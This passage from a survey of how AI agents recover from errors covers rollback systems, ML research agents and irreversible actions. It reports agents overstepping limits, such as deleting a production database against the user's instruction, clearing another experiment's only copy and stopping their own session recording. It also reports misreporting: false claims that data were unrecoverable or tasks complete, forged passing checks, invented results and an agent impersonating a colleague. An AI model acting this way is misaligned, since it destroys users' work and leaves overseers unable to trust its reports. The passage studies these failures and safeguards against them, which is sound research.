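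The comparison with starting afresh is also uneven. Agents that started afresh had to do so after every rejection, however small the defect, while agents with AgentRewind could fix a small defect on the spot. The restarted agents also worked from notes made by a script that copied the checking program's feedback, whereas agents with AgentRewind wrote their own account of what had gone wrong. An agent that wrote its own notes and chose when to start over might come closer to the results with AgentRewind.

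When Zhuang and colleagues removed the notes from AgentRewind, success on MettleBench with GPT-5.4 fell from 87.8% to 51.2%, below the 62.2% for agents that continued without going back. Without a note, the agent returns to an earlier point with no record of having been there. The researchers also set the model to always choose its most likely output, so an agent in the same position would tend to make the same choice again. With more randomness, the notes might matter less.

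Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9%, little better than continuing. Restoring the context but not the files gave 43.9%, the worst result. In that case, the agent works from an outdated description of the folder. A harness that only shortens or resets the conversation after a mistake could create the same mismatch.

In a separate test, the researchers took 50 runs in which a continuing agent had got stuck and started two new agents from copies of each final state. The agent that could only continue finished 4 of the 50 tasks, and the one that could also roll back finished 15. Using the same starting states removes differences in task difficulty, but it biases the test against continuing, which had already failed in all 50 runs.

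One task shows what each response keeps and loses. The agent had to repair a library that reads astronomical images, then build a catalogue of images without changing six deliberately corrupt test files. The agent that continued after its mistake had repaired the library, but it ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. It made new corrupt files, but they didn't match the originals. The agent that started afresh got the originals back each time but lost its repairs to the library, and none of its 26 further attempts met every requirement. The agent with AgentRewind used the same wrong setting, rolled back to just before it ran the catalogue program, and finished the task.

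MettleBench suits rollback in some ways. Its tasks include many ordinary operations that the tools can't reverse, such as overwriting a source file. The checking program also reports whenever the work is wrong. An agent whose error goes unreported may never roll back. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their system relies on outside checks to reveal that a run is stuck.

### When the agent has to find its own way back

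A harness can't take snapshots of every environment. An agent that works on a company's live website, for instance, may have to undo its mistakes with further actions. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied how well agents do this on desktop tasks.

The first experiment tested the ideal case, in which the agent returns exactly to an earlier state. The agent EvoCUA-32B got five new attempts at tasks it had failed, starting from the beginning, from the step before its error, from a random earlier step, or from a step that a language model chose. The agent did better from each of the later starting points than from the beginning, and the difference was largest when it had few attempts.

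The researchers then put several agents in a wrong state, one or five steps away from a path that led to success, to see whether they could return on their own. They counted a return as successful if the screen matched the earlier state and the remaining actions of the original path still completed the task. When the agents continued with the task, EvoCUA-32B went back in under 1% of cases, and even the strongest models rarely did. An agent can sometimes solve a task without going back, so these low return rates don't show that the agents all failed the task. An explicit instruction to restore a particular earlier state raised the return rate by about 18 percentage points on average.

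The instruction had little effect on the success rate for whole tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 70.3% to 71.8%, and EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Both changes are about as large as the variation between repeated tests. Some agents acted as if they had fully returned to an earlier state when they had not. One scrolled to find a font in a menu that was no longer open. This is similar to what happened when AgentRewind restored agents' context but not their files.

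### Choosing between the three

| Response | Damaged files | False beliefs and failed commands | Work it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Stay until the agent repairs them | Stay in the context | None |
| Roll back with notes | Return to their state at the checkpoint | Disappear if they arose after the checkpoint, unless the notes repeat them | Everything after the checkpoint, including sound work |
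| Start afresh with notes | Return to their original state | Disappear, unless the notes repeat them | Everything |

Continuing suits errors that leave nothing to undo. After a crash on a misspelt column name, for example, a rollback would only discard the error message that identified the problem. Rolling back suits an error with a clear starting point, such as the bad split, because the agent can keep the data preparation that came before it. Starting afresh suits a mistake that affected the run from the beginning. If the agent has been predicting deaths when the researcher asked about readmissions, little of its work is worth keeping.

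The choice between rolling back and starting afresh depends on how far the agent can trust its earlier work. Suppose a task has 60 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and it discovers at step 50 that it went wrong at step 40. If it rolls back to the end of step 39, it has an 81% chance of completing the remaining 21 steps without an error. If it starts afresh, it has a 55% chance of completing all 60. But rolling back preserves any other error in the first 39 steps, so it is the better choice only if the chance that those steps are correct is above 68%, the agent's chance of getting them right if it redid them (0.99³⁹). Ignoring the effort of repeating work, an agent should keep earlier steps when it is more confident in them than in its ability to redo them.

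The agent also has to know where the error began. Even the best judges that Rahman and colleagues tested usually missed the exact step in long runs, so an agent that returns to the step before the apparent mistake may still be past the real one. Going back further discards some correct work but is less likely to keep the error. In the desktop experiment, returning to a random earlier step worked, which suggests that a rollback can help even when it misses the exact step.

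## Debugging and failed experiments in machine learning research agents

An agent that runs machine learning experiments can continue, go back or start over at many points in a single run. Often the harness makes this choice. It keeps every program the model has written and, after each result, selects which one the model should work on next.

### The draft, debug and improve loop

*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) describes how AIDE, an open-source agent, works. Each attempt is a complete program that prepares the data, trains a model and measures its accuracy on held-out validation data. The harness arranges the programs in a tree, where each one branches off the program it modifies. After every attempt, a fixed rule determines whether the language model drafts a new solution from scratch, debugs one that failed, or makes a single change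 to improve one that works.

The harness then runs the new program. If the program crashes, the harness marks it as buggy. If it finishes, its validation score helps decide what the model works on next. The model receives short summaries of earlier solutions and their scores instead of the full history. It sees an error message only when it is debugging the program that produced it.

ML-Master, a later agent, uses the same three operations but explores several branches in parallel. It rewards a program only if the program runs without a bug and beats the best score so far, and it balances each branch's rewards against how often it has already tried that branch.

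This loop handles crashes well because the harness always detects them and can test a repair by rerunning the program. But a rule that favours high scores would reward the bad split in the hospital task, and the loop would then build later improvements on the leaked data.

### The same bug, many times over

Because error messages stay in one branch, the other branches can run into the same bug. Au and colleagues measured how much this hinders agents on nine prediction tasks with tabular data, most from competitions on the data science site Kaggle. They ran each agent ten times per task with different random seeds. Each run used GPT-5-mini and had two hours and 22 processor cores.

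One study compared plain AIDE with a version that had a debug consultant, which keeps a shared record of known bugs. When a program crashes, the consultant stores the type of error and the code that caused it. When a later attempt gets around the bug, the consultant adds the code that worked. Every new attempt receives a list of banned patterns and their replacements. The consultant also abandons any branch whose program times out or leaves an empty log.

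The table compares 90 runs of each version. A bug streak is a series of consecutive buggy attempts, and the agent escapes it when it next writes a working program.

| Measure | Plain AIDE | AIDE with the shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a valid submission | 73 | 90 |
| Bug streaks escaped | 86.2% | 96.8% |
| Bug streaks escaped at the first attempt | 41.4% | 72.4% |
| Average attempts to escape | 6.43 | 1.40 |
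| Attempts that repeated a known bug | 46.0% | 7.8% |
| Attempts that ran without error | 54.7% | 79.0% |
| Gold medals (top 10% of human competitors) | 22 | 38 |

One frequent bug came from LightGBM, a widely used library for this kind of prediction. The installed version no longer accepts an argument for stopping training early, but GPT-5-mini kept using it. In one run on a rainfall task, plain AIDE made 74 attempts, and only two worked. With the shared record and the same seed, 31 of 39 attempts worked. The agent had time to combine three models, and its score rose from 0.875 to 0.952 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

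If every repair attempt had the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts, the average number of attempts would be one divided by that chance. With the shared record, the success rate of 0.724 predicts 1.38 attempts, very close to the observed 1.40. For plain AIDE, which lacks the record, the rate of 0.414 predicts 2.4 attempts, far below the observed 6.43. Plain AIDE's repairs therefore tended to fail repeatedly for the same reason, a risk discussed in the earlier section on retries. Au and colleagues suggest that what a model learned in training often overrides the error message, so it keeps producing the same code.

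The record improved reliability more than it improved the models that AIDE built. The average score rose on six of the nine tasks and fell slightly on the others. Two of the tasks where it fell, S5E8 and S5E12, were among the three where plain AIDE's programs crashed most. Plain AIDE's averages on those two tasks cover only the 6 and 7 runs out of ten that produced a valid submission, so they leave out its worst results. Much of the medal gain came from a single task, where plain AIDE earned no medals and AIDE with the record earned ten. If all ten were gold, that task accounts for 10 of the 16 extra golds.

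With the record, 69% of runs produced a working program on the first attempt, compared with 3% without it. Part of this gain may come from entries left by earlier runs, because a record that starts empty can't help with a first attempt. The 46% of attempts that repeated a known bug probably used less than 46% of the computing time, because a program that crashes usually stops early.

The study covers small tasks and one inexpensive model. Au and colleagues estimate that repeating it on a frontier model would cost tens of thousands of dollars. A stronger model might need fewer attempts to get past an outdated argument, so the record might help it less. But libraries keep changing after any model's training cutoff.

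The record also has to include the reason for a failure. In another experiment, the researchers adjusted the loop to encourage ML-Master to tune its models' settings, which led it to write tuning code that crashed. ML-Master's memory marked the code as buggy without giving the agent the reason, and the agent kept trying variants of it.

### Choosing which branch to abandon

Au and colleagues also tested a way of leaving branches that keep failing. When the same error recurs along a branch, the harness returns to the point where it first appeared and uses Thompson sampling to choose among the alternatives there. It keeps two numbers for each alternative, α and β, both starting at 1. After an attempt with reward r, which ranges from 0 for a buggy program to 1 for the best, it adds r to α and 1 − r to β. It then draws a random number for each alternative from the beta distribution with parameters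 α and β, whose average is α/(α + β), and picks the alternative with the highest draw.

Suppose one alternative has failed three times and another has earned a reward of 0.8 twice. Their averages are 1/5 = 0.2 and 2.6/4 = 0.65, so the harness will usually pick the second. It will still occasionally return to the first, which helps if the early failures had a trivial cause.

With all other settings equal, Thompson sampling reduced the number of runs without a valid submission from 33 of 90 to 15. Both versions began with 20 drafts, whereas AIDE normally begins with five. In the debugging experiment, plain AIDE had only 17 runs without a valid submission, so Thompson sampling may mainly have offset failures that came with the extra drafts.

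An agent can retry with or without seeing the error message. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 write practice tasks for training smaller research agents, then tested each task by attempting it. When the attempt crashed or returned an unusable score, their harness randomly either gave GPT-5 the error log and asked for a repair, or had it write the code again without the log. Mixing the two produced more working tasks than either alone, because repair alone tended to keep a flawed design and rewriting alone threw away useful work. Even with the mixture, 359 of 914 candidate tasks never ran properly.

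### When an experiment runs and the result is poor

An experiment that runs but gives a disappointing result leaves no error message to start from. Suppose the agent in the hospital task tests whether doctors' notes improve the prediction of readmissions, and the accuracy doesn't change. If the notes contain nothing useful, the agent should drop the idea. If the test set is too small to show an improvement, the agent should redesign the experiment. If the code reads the column of notes as blank, the agent should fix the code. The result looks the same in all three cases. AIDE's loop would treat the program as a working solution with a mediocre score and would not debug it.

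Analyzing the data could help distinguish between these explanations, but the agents that Au and colleagues tested made little use of such analysis. When the researchers inserted a deliberately misleading data analysis into the agents' context, AIDE acknowledged it in 21% of cases, and it affected AIDE's choice of input variables in 5%. Performance did not change significantly. However, an agent that ignores a misleading analysis might also ignore a sound one showing that some patients appear more than once.

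### Diagnosis by competing explanations

Research agents often respond to a failed experiment with a single reflection, in which the model reads the logs, writes one explanation and acts on it. The model may settle on whatever is easiest to change, such as a training setting, when the real problem is the design of the experiment. SAGE, a system that Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026) present in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, makes the model consider several explanations before it acts:

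1. If an experiment produced no measurements, SAGE treats this as a coding failure and repairs the code separately.
2. For other failures, the model proposes three to five explanations. Each one must cite evidence from the run, blame either the method or the experimental design, and suggest a fix.
3. A separate call to the model, with instructions to be sceptical, checks the explanations against the evidence and scores how serious each one is, from 0 to 1.
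4. A fixed rule converts the most serious explanation into an action. The mildest is to accept the result, and the most drastic is to abandon the hypothesis.
5. Another call judges whether the result is a valid measurement. If it is at least 60% confident that the result is valid, SAGE may refine the experiment but not abandon the hypothesis.

The last step protects small or negative effects, which may be correct findings. The evidence for the explanations includes measures of how the results changed over successive versions of the experiment, such as the decay, which is 1 minus the ratio of the last gain to the first. For scores of 0.70, 0.76, 0.78 and 0.785, the first gain is 0.06 and the last is 0.005, so the decay is about 0.92. A value near 1 suggests that progress has stalled.

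Ma and colleagues tested SAGE on 12 research topics, half of them in machine learning and the others in fields such as statistics and quantum computing. SAGE obtained task-relevant measurements on 11 topics, while the same system with ordinary reflection did so on 5. Two of the reflection version's failures were caused by a software fault or a failed call to the model, unrelated to how it handled errors. Excluding those two topics, SAGE succeeded on 9 of 10 and the reflection version on 5 of 10. SAGE succeeded on every topic where the reflection version did, and on four others. If the two were equally good, all four differences would favour SAGE by chance about one time in 16.

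The result doesn't show that the competing explanations caused the improvement. Most of the reflection version's failures came from code that didn't run or didn't measure anything, such as a program that stopped after 0.03 seconds. SAGE handles such failures before it generates any explanations. SAGE also made more repair attempts on some topics, while the reflection version never tried more than two. Ma and colleagues credit the whole recovery process rather than any one part.

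Two cases give better evidence for the diagnosis itself. On a forecasting topic, SAGE first repaired a program that ran no experiment. The next results contained implausibly large errors, which SAGE traced to a mistake in the formula for the error measure. On a statistics topic, it noticed that supposedly different experimental conditions had given identical outputs. Both errors were silent, and SAGE could find them only by comparing the results with what they should have looked like.

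SAGE also abandoned its hypothesis on two topics, each time after what the researchers call a "phantom run". On at least one of these topics, the run left no usable data. A run without usable data is not evidence against a hypothesis, so SAGE may have discarded ideas it had not tested.

The papers were still not good when their experiments produced measurements. A strict language-model reviewer gave every paper from both versions between 2 and 3 points out of 10. SAGE checks the numbers in its tables against the measured values but doesn't check its descriptions of methods, and one paper named a dataset that the experiment had not used.

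### Finding a flaw and reporting the result anyway

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for failures across the whole research process. Its collection, AutoResearchEval, contains 800 runs on 100 tasks drawn from published papers in seven scientific fields. Eight combinations of model and harness each attempted every task once, from planning the study to writing it up and reviewing it. The runs averaged 92 steps.

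Experts read runs and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. A language-model agent with access to the code, logs and data then looked for these patterns in all 800 runs. On the 50 runs that the experts had also labelled, it agreed well with them (Cohen's kappa of 0.75). A model that read only the transcript reached 0.53, because many failures can be seen only by comparing the report with the files.

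The judge found 12,712 failures, about 16 per run. Engineering problems such as crashes made up 7.9%. This doesn't mean that agents rarely write faulty code, since a bug that the agent fixes on the way presumably leaves no lasting failure to count. The most common patterns concern what the agent concluded and reported:

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent identifies a critical flaw in its own review but reports the conclusion unchanged | 82.5% |
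| The report overclaims or hides negative results | 78.1% |
| The method doesn't support the conclusion | 77.5% |
| The code doesn't do what the report describes | 72.1% |

Fei and colleagues conclude that agents lack a "metacognitive loop", meaning that the agents don't check their output against their findings, revise it when it doesn't hold up, or question their approach. In the researchers' view, the files an agent creates already contain the evidence against most of its failed claims, but the agent doesn't compare the claims with that evidence.

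In one run, an agent was estimating the physical parameters behind six simulated systems and was graded on its average score across them. After four attempts, five scores lay between −2.4 and +0.9, and the sixth, for a fluid flow problem, was −12.1. The agent correctly noted that the fluid score dominated the average. It made one unsuccessful attempt to improve that score, then worked on another problem and raised its score from 0.38 to 0.79. This lifted the average by 0.07, less than a half-point improvement on the fluid problem would have.

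The 82.5% figure suggests that detection is less of an obstacle than in the studies of ordinary runs, at least when the task includes a review. The agent has written down the flaw, but the harness doesn't require it to revise the report. Fei and colleagues suggest that a harness could refuse a report until the agent had changed either the result or the claim, though they did not test this. Such a rule would not help with hypotheses the agent never considered, since those leave nothing to compare.

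The figure belongs to a group of patterns that the researchers label as less reliable, because human experts also found them harder to judge. People sometimes publish results whose weaknesses they know, so counting the same patterns in human studies would make the rate easier to interpret. Fei and colleagues also attribute the problem to the models rather than the harnesses, because it appeared in all eight combinations of model and harness. But no model ran in more than one harness, and six of the eight combinations used Claude Code, so the design can't separate the two well.

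*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), an independent benchmark, tested whether agents could rediscover published findings about machine learning by designing and running their own experiments. Here too, most failures came from planning the research and drawing conclusions, and fewer came from writing and running code. The tested models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now more than a year old.

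### Two projects judged by the original researchers

The most detailed evidence on how agents respond to failed hypotheses comes from two projects. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took research questions from two unpublished conference submissions and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls and additional money for computing. The people who wrote the original submissions then graded the agent's paper.

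The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, and when four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, one agent found and fixed the cause. People had to repair only one technical problem, a bug in the harness. The agents also caught mistakes in their results. When a repeat experiment briefly seemed to overturn a finding, one agent checked the statistics and found an error. Helper agents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, noticed each time.

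The original researchers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They considered the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as the results were negative. One project was to detect distribution shift, where the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. The agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it tried no new approach and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

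A simple calculation shows why the leap is so large. Suppose each approach has a 30% chance of working, and a small experiment detects a working approach only 40% of the time. After a negative result, the chance that the approach works is

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7) = 20%.

If the six approaches are independent, the chance that at least one of them works is still 1 − 0.8⁶, or about 74%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the agent needed larger experiments before it could reject the idea. Under SAGE's rules, this would count as a design flaw.

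Criticism didn't change the agents' direction either. Both had access to automated reviewers, and the agents' own review process never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds. Many of the objections matched those of the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, much like the agents in AutoResearchEval. They could have started a helper agent with no record of the failed approaches, but they rarely used helpers to start over. Both runs ended with over half of the model-call budget unspent.

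Kirgis and colleagues repeated the distribution-shift project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex. That agent also produced an underpowered study without a new contribution, but it had the opposite problem with money. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and when it began to scale up a candidate, it had too little left to test the candidate properly.

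Two projects can't establish how often agents fail in this way. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions themselves. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure instead, which may have pushed them towards broad negative claims. Faults in the harness erased part of the agent's context 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the two runs failed in similar ways. They disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they have released the reviews and much of the other material so that others can check their interpretation.

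### How often researchers step in

OpenAI has published figures on research agents used inside the company, where people can correct them along the way. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the agents took over some troubleshooting from internal support teams but rarely did high-level planning.

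Over the previous six months, OpenAI's agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successful attempts at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This figure comes from Irtafax's Ukrainian-language account of OpenAI's report, *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*. It does not measure how often agents failed to recover from errors, since a researcher may intervene to correct an error, answer a question or change the goal. It also excludes attempts that failed despite help.

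OpenAI estimates that the agents have since become more independent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed without human intervention rose from 13% in March to 35% in October, and the share of two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing software that runs finished models for users. Researchers still have to check the results closely, because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

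## Which errors in machine learning research can be undone

A researcher can correct some of an agent's mistakes weeks later, while others become permanent within seconds. An error in a machine learning project is recoverable only if four conditions hold:

1. Someone notices it before anyone relies on the result.
2. The state from before the error still exists, or the agent can rebuild it.
3. Enough time, computing power and money remain to redo the affected work.
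4. No effect of the error has left the agent's reach.

The bad split in the hospital task meets all four conditions when it happens. The admissions table is intact, a new split takes seconds, and nobody else has seen the accuracy figure. The error becomes harder to undo as the project goes on. If the agent notices it six hours before the deadline and needs ten hours to train the models again, it doesn't have enough time left. If the researcher has already given the figure to the hospital, the agent can't undo some of the effects.

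Meeting the conditions makes a repair possible, but the agent still has to carry it out. Wang and colleagues used the annotating model to assess whether restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in each of their 95 failed runs. According to the model, it would have been enough in 35. In most of the others, the model's output indicated that the agent would have repeated its faulty plan, and in four, that the error had spread to state shared with other agents. Nobody reran the tasks to test these judgments. None of the runs changed a system outside the agents' control, so they give no evidence about errors that affect such systems.

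### From the data to the report

The table follows the hospital project through its stages, with the condition that each error breaks and the cheapest safeguard against it.

| Stage | Error | Condition it breaks | Cheapest safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The agent overwrites the admissions table | Earlier state, unless the hospital can export the table again | Make the original file read-only |
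| Code | Shape mismatch: two arrays have sizes that don't fit together | Usually none | Run the whole script on a few rows first |
| Training | Wrong learning rate | Usually none, but noticing if the agent blames the idea instead | Try several rates in short runs |
| Training | The run diverges, with checkpoints | None | Keep several checkpoints, not only the latest |
| Training | The run diverges, without checkpoints | Budget, if too little time remains to start again | Save a checkpoint at regular intervals |
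| Evaluation | The agent uses test data to choose a model | Earlier state, because the test data are no longer unseen | Store the test outcomes where the agent can't read them |
| Evaluation | The agent deletes the only copy of the results | Earlier state, or budget if it can run the experiments again | Copy results to storage that the agent can't delete from |
| Report | The researcher publishes a false finding | Noticing in time, and reach | Have someone independent check the result before release |

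A shape mismatch normally crashes the script at once, so the agent loses only a minute, but some mismatches don't cause a crash. In NumPy, a Python library, subtracting a plain list of 1,000 outcomes from a column of 1,000 predictions gives a table of a million differences, because the library stretches both to fit. If the agent trains a model to minimize the average squared difference, the model learns to predict the same average risk for every patient. The code is easy to fix, but only if somebody notices that the predictions are all alike and looks for the cause.

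The learning rate sets how much each training update changes the model. If it is much too low, the model barely improves. The agent can train again with a higher rate and lose only computing time. But if the agent has already concluded from the faulty result that, for example, doctors' notes don't help predict hospital readmissions, and has moved on, it may never return to the idea.

If the learning rate is too high, training can diverge, which means the model's errors grow instead of shrinking. Suppose training takes eight hours, the agent has twelve, and the run diverges at hour six. With a checkpoint from hour five, the agent can lower the rate, train for the remaining three hours and finish at hour nine. Without one, it has to start again and would finish at hour fourteen, two hours past its limit. The latest checkpoint may already be damaged if the problem began before it became visible,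 so older ones are worth keeping too.

If results are deleted, the agent can run the experiments again and should get nearly the same numbers, as long as the code, the data and the random seeds survive and the budget covers the reruns. Some results can't be produced again, such as the answers of volunteers who took part once, or the outputs of a commercial model that its provider has since withdrawn.

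A published false finding is the hardest of these errors to undo. Researchers can correct or withdraw the paper, but they can't find everyone who has built on it. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a 2023 newsletter post, a prominent 2020 oncology paper in *Nature* had gathered over 600 citations before anyone found data leakage in it.

### Test data that the agent has already seen

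Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the outcome that comes from how people collected, sampled or prepared the data. Because the relationship doesn't exist in the population of interest, the model usually looks better than it is. They distinguish eight types. Four arise when researchers fail to keep training and test data apart, for example by selecting input variables on both together. One is the use of an input the model shouldn't have, such as a prescription for blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. The other three concern test data that differ from the cases the researchers care about. The bad split in the hospital task is one of these, because the researcher wants to know how well the model predicts for new patients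 and the test file contains old ones.

Human researchers make these mistakes often. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. In one review of legal research, 156 of 171 papers had such problems. These totals don't show what share of all research has leakage, because they cover only fields where someone looked for it. Kapoor and Narayanan treat their count as a lower bound, because most reviewers read the papers but not the code.

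Leakage that comes from the code is often reversible. Kapoor and Narayanan examined four political science studies in which complex machine learning models seemed to predict civil wars far better than logistic regression, a much older statistical method. One of the errors they found was filling in missing values for the training and test data together. When they corrected the errors and reran the analyses, the complex models were no longer substantively better. Nobody could have found the errors by reading the papers, but they were straightforward to fix with the data and code.

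Correcting the script doesn't fully undo the error of choosing a model with test data. Suppose the agent trains 20 models, scores them all on the test file and reports the best score. It can correct the script in a minute so that the next choice relies on separate validation data. But the test file was supposed to represent patients nobody had seen, and the agent now knows which models suit these patients. Deleting the scores doesn't help if the agent keeps the model or settings it chose because of them.

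If an agent tests 20 models on the same 1,000 patients and each model is really right 90% of the time, the best score will be about 91.8% on average, assuming the models err independently. Models trained on the same data make similar mistakes, so the best score is less inflated than that, but the agent doesn't know by how much. It therefore can't correct the score by subtracting the inflation.

A harness can try erasing the agent's memory of the test scores, which isn't possible with a human researcher. If it restores both the files and the context to the moment before the first test score, the agent continues without that information. The agent must not carry notes about the scores back with it, although notes carried back were what made rollback effective in the experiments with AgentRewind. The decision to roll back must not depend on the score either, because a harness that restores the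 agent after each poor test result and stops at a good one is choosing a model on the test data.

Otherwise, the agent needs test data not used anywhere in the work. The hospital could supply next month's admissions, but the agent would have to wait for them. For a study of past civil wars, there may be no new data for decades.

Preventing test-set leakage takes much less work than repairing it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that in prediction competitions, an independent party prepares the data and participants can't see the held-out part until the end. In most scientific work, the researcher has the whole dataset from the start. A harness can take the organiser's role by keeping the test patients' outcomes outside the agent's environment and returning a single score after the agent has made its final choice.

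### Irreversible actions in successful runs

Rahman and colleagues also audited the runs in TRAVERSE for unsafe actions, whether or not the agent had solved the task. They used a keyword search to find candidates, then had a language model read each run and judge whether the action was necessary and reversible and whether the agent had acknowledged the risk. The main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 65 actions. It classified all 65 as unnecessary for the task and 75% as irreversible, and in 97% of cases it found no sign that the agent had acknowledged a risk. The most common unsafe actions were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

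In one run, the disk filled up while an agent was building a software project. The agent made room by clearing the largest directory it could find, then finished the build and passed. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, which Rahman and colleagues describe as weeks of lost computation, and the outcome of the run gave no one a reason to look for the loss. Another agent deleted the packages installed in its environment, and one stopped the process recording its own session, in a run that still counted as solved. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when agents cleared files or freed other resources to keep going.

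Only 3 to 14 solved runs, depending on the judge, included an irreversible, destructive action. By the published counts, agents solved about 1,150 of the 2,518 tasks, so the rate is 0.3% to 1.2%. At that rate, an agent that solves 300 tasks a year would destroy something in about one to four of them.

It is uncertain whether an action was irreversible, because a transcript may not show a backup stored elsewhere. Benchmark tasks also tend to run in disposable copies of a computer, and resetting the copy would probably have restored the deleted directory. A researcher who lets an agent work directly on a shared machine usually can't reset it this way.

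These actions are hard to find afterwards. More than half (54%) fell on steps that the human annotators had labelled correct. The annotators labelled a step wrong only if it took the agent away from solving the task, and deleting someone else's experiment doesn't do that. Rahman and colleagues report that a search for fixed text patterns would have missed 77% of the actions. They don't explain how this fits with the keyword search that proposed the candidates.

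Some agents also faked success, for example by writing placeholder solutions or forging a passing check. They did this most often in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check. A made-up result destroys nothing, and a researcher who notices it in time can discard it.

### Lost files and a false name

Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts two incidents from July 2025 that involved users' own data, based on the users' posts. In one, Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. The agent deleted his production database, which held the application's live data, although he had told it not to change anything. It then told him that a rollback was impossible and the data were gone for good, but he tried the rollback anyway and got the data back.

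In the other incident, a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move the files in a folder into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent treated it as successful. It then moved the files one by one to the missing subfolder and lost them. When a destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can treat its name as a file name, so that each file overwrites the one before it. The agent checked the original folder, found it empty and reported that this stage was complete. When the user asked it to reverse the move, it searched for the files in a folder that had never existed.

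The evidence for both incidents comes from the users' reports, and the post about Gemini CLI is no longer online. But the sequence of events resembles the benchmark run in which an agent built a website in the wrong folder.

Wang and colleagues describe a better-documented case, whose complete log is public, although it took place in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of looking for Alex Turner, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's files and context would not have removed the false name, because the name was stored in the chat system.

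### Impossible to undo, or never undone

The three cases are irreversible in different senses. Lemkin's database was recoverable, although the agent said it wasn't. The agent in the simulated company could have restored the account's name with one more change, but it never noticed the error. The overwritten files were permanently lost if the user had no backup. Only losses of this last kind are irreversible in principle and belong in u, the share of errors that caps what repair can achieve.

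Most measurements of agents don't separate permanent errors from errors that a better agent could have fixed. Zhao and colleagues, for example, marked the point in terminal runs after which the agent never recovered, but a more capable agent might have recovered from the same state. Similarly, a low recovery rate may mean that the errors were permanent or that the agent was bad at fixing them.

Dokme and colleagues did try to separate the two. In their collection, u is 12% if only the errors they proved unfixable are counted, and 56% if the unsettled ones are also unfixable. The range is this wide even though the researchers could examine every error without time pressure. For ordinary runs, u would probably be lower, because they chose errors that had already changed a record.

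Better models, clearer error messages and more attempts can help agents undo reversible errors that they currently fail to undo, but not errors that are irreversible in principle. Any remedy for those has to be in place before the agent acts.

### How safeguards change what is reversible

An overwritten dataset can be recovered from a backup only if the agent can't damage the backup too. An agent that frees disk space by clearing the largest directory might delete the backups. Vanlightly therefore recommends secure, read-only backups. He also suggests keeping every version of the data and logging each operation before carrying it out, so that a person can reconstruct what happened even if the agent can't.

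Read-only access prevents data loss. When an agent tries to overwrite a table, the command fails with a message, which is the kind of error that agents notice most reliably. An instruction not to touch the data, like the one Lemkin had given, doesn't have this effect.

Asking a person to confirm each deletion would probably have saved the long experiment, if the person had recognised the directory. But confirmation takes attention, and people who approve many harmless requests may stop reading them. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects. A less demanding rule is to move files to a holding folder and delete them a week later. This protects against most careless deletions, but not against those an agent makes because the disk is full.

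Restoring a snapshot doesn't recall an email, so effects on outside systems need other safeguards, such as delaying the effect. Wang and colleagues describe Cordon, a system that queues an agent's outgoing actions and checks the whole set before releasing any of them. In a research project, the queue might hold a journal submission or a message to the hospital. Until an item is released, an error in it is as easy to correct as an error in a file.

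If the effect can't be delayed, the agent may be able to offset it afterwards, for instance with a refund after a mistaken payment, though that can fail too. A rollback can make matters worse, because the restored agent may have no record of what it has already sent. Wang and colleagues cite security researchers who found such faults in existing agent frameworks and demonstrated a double payment after a rollback.

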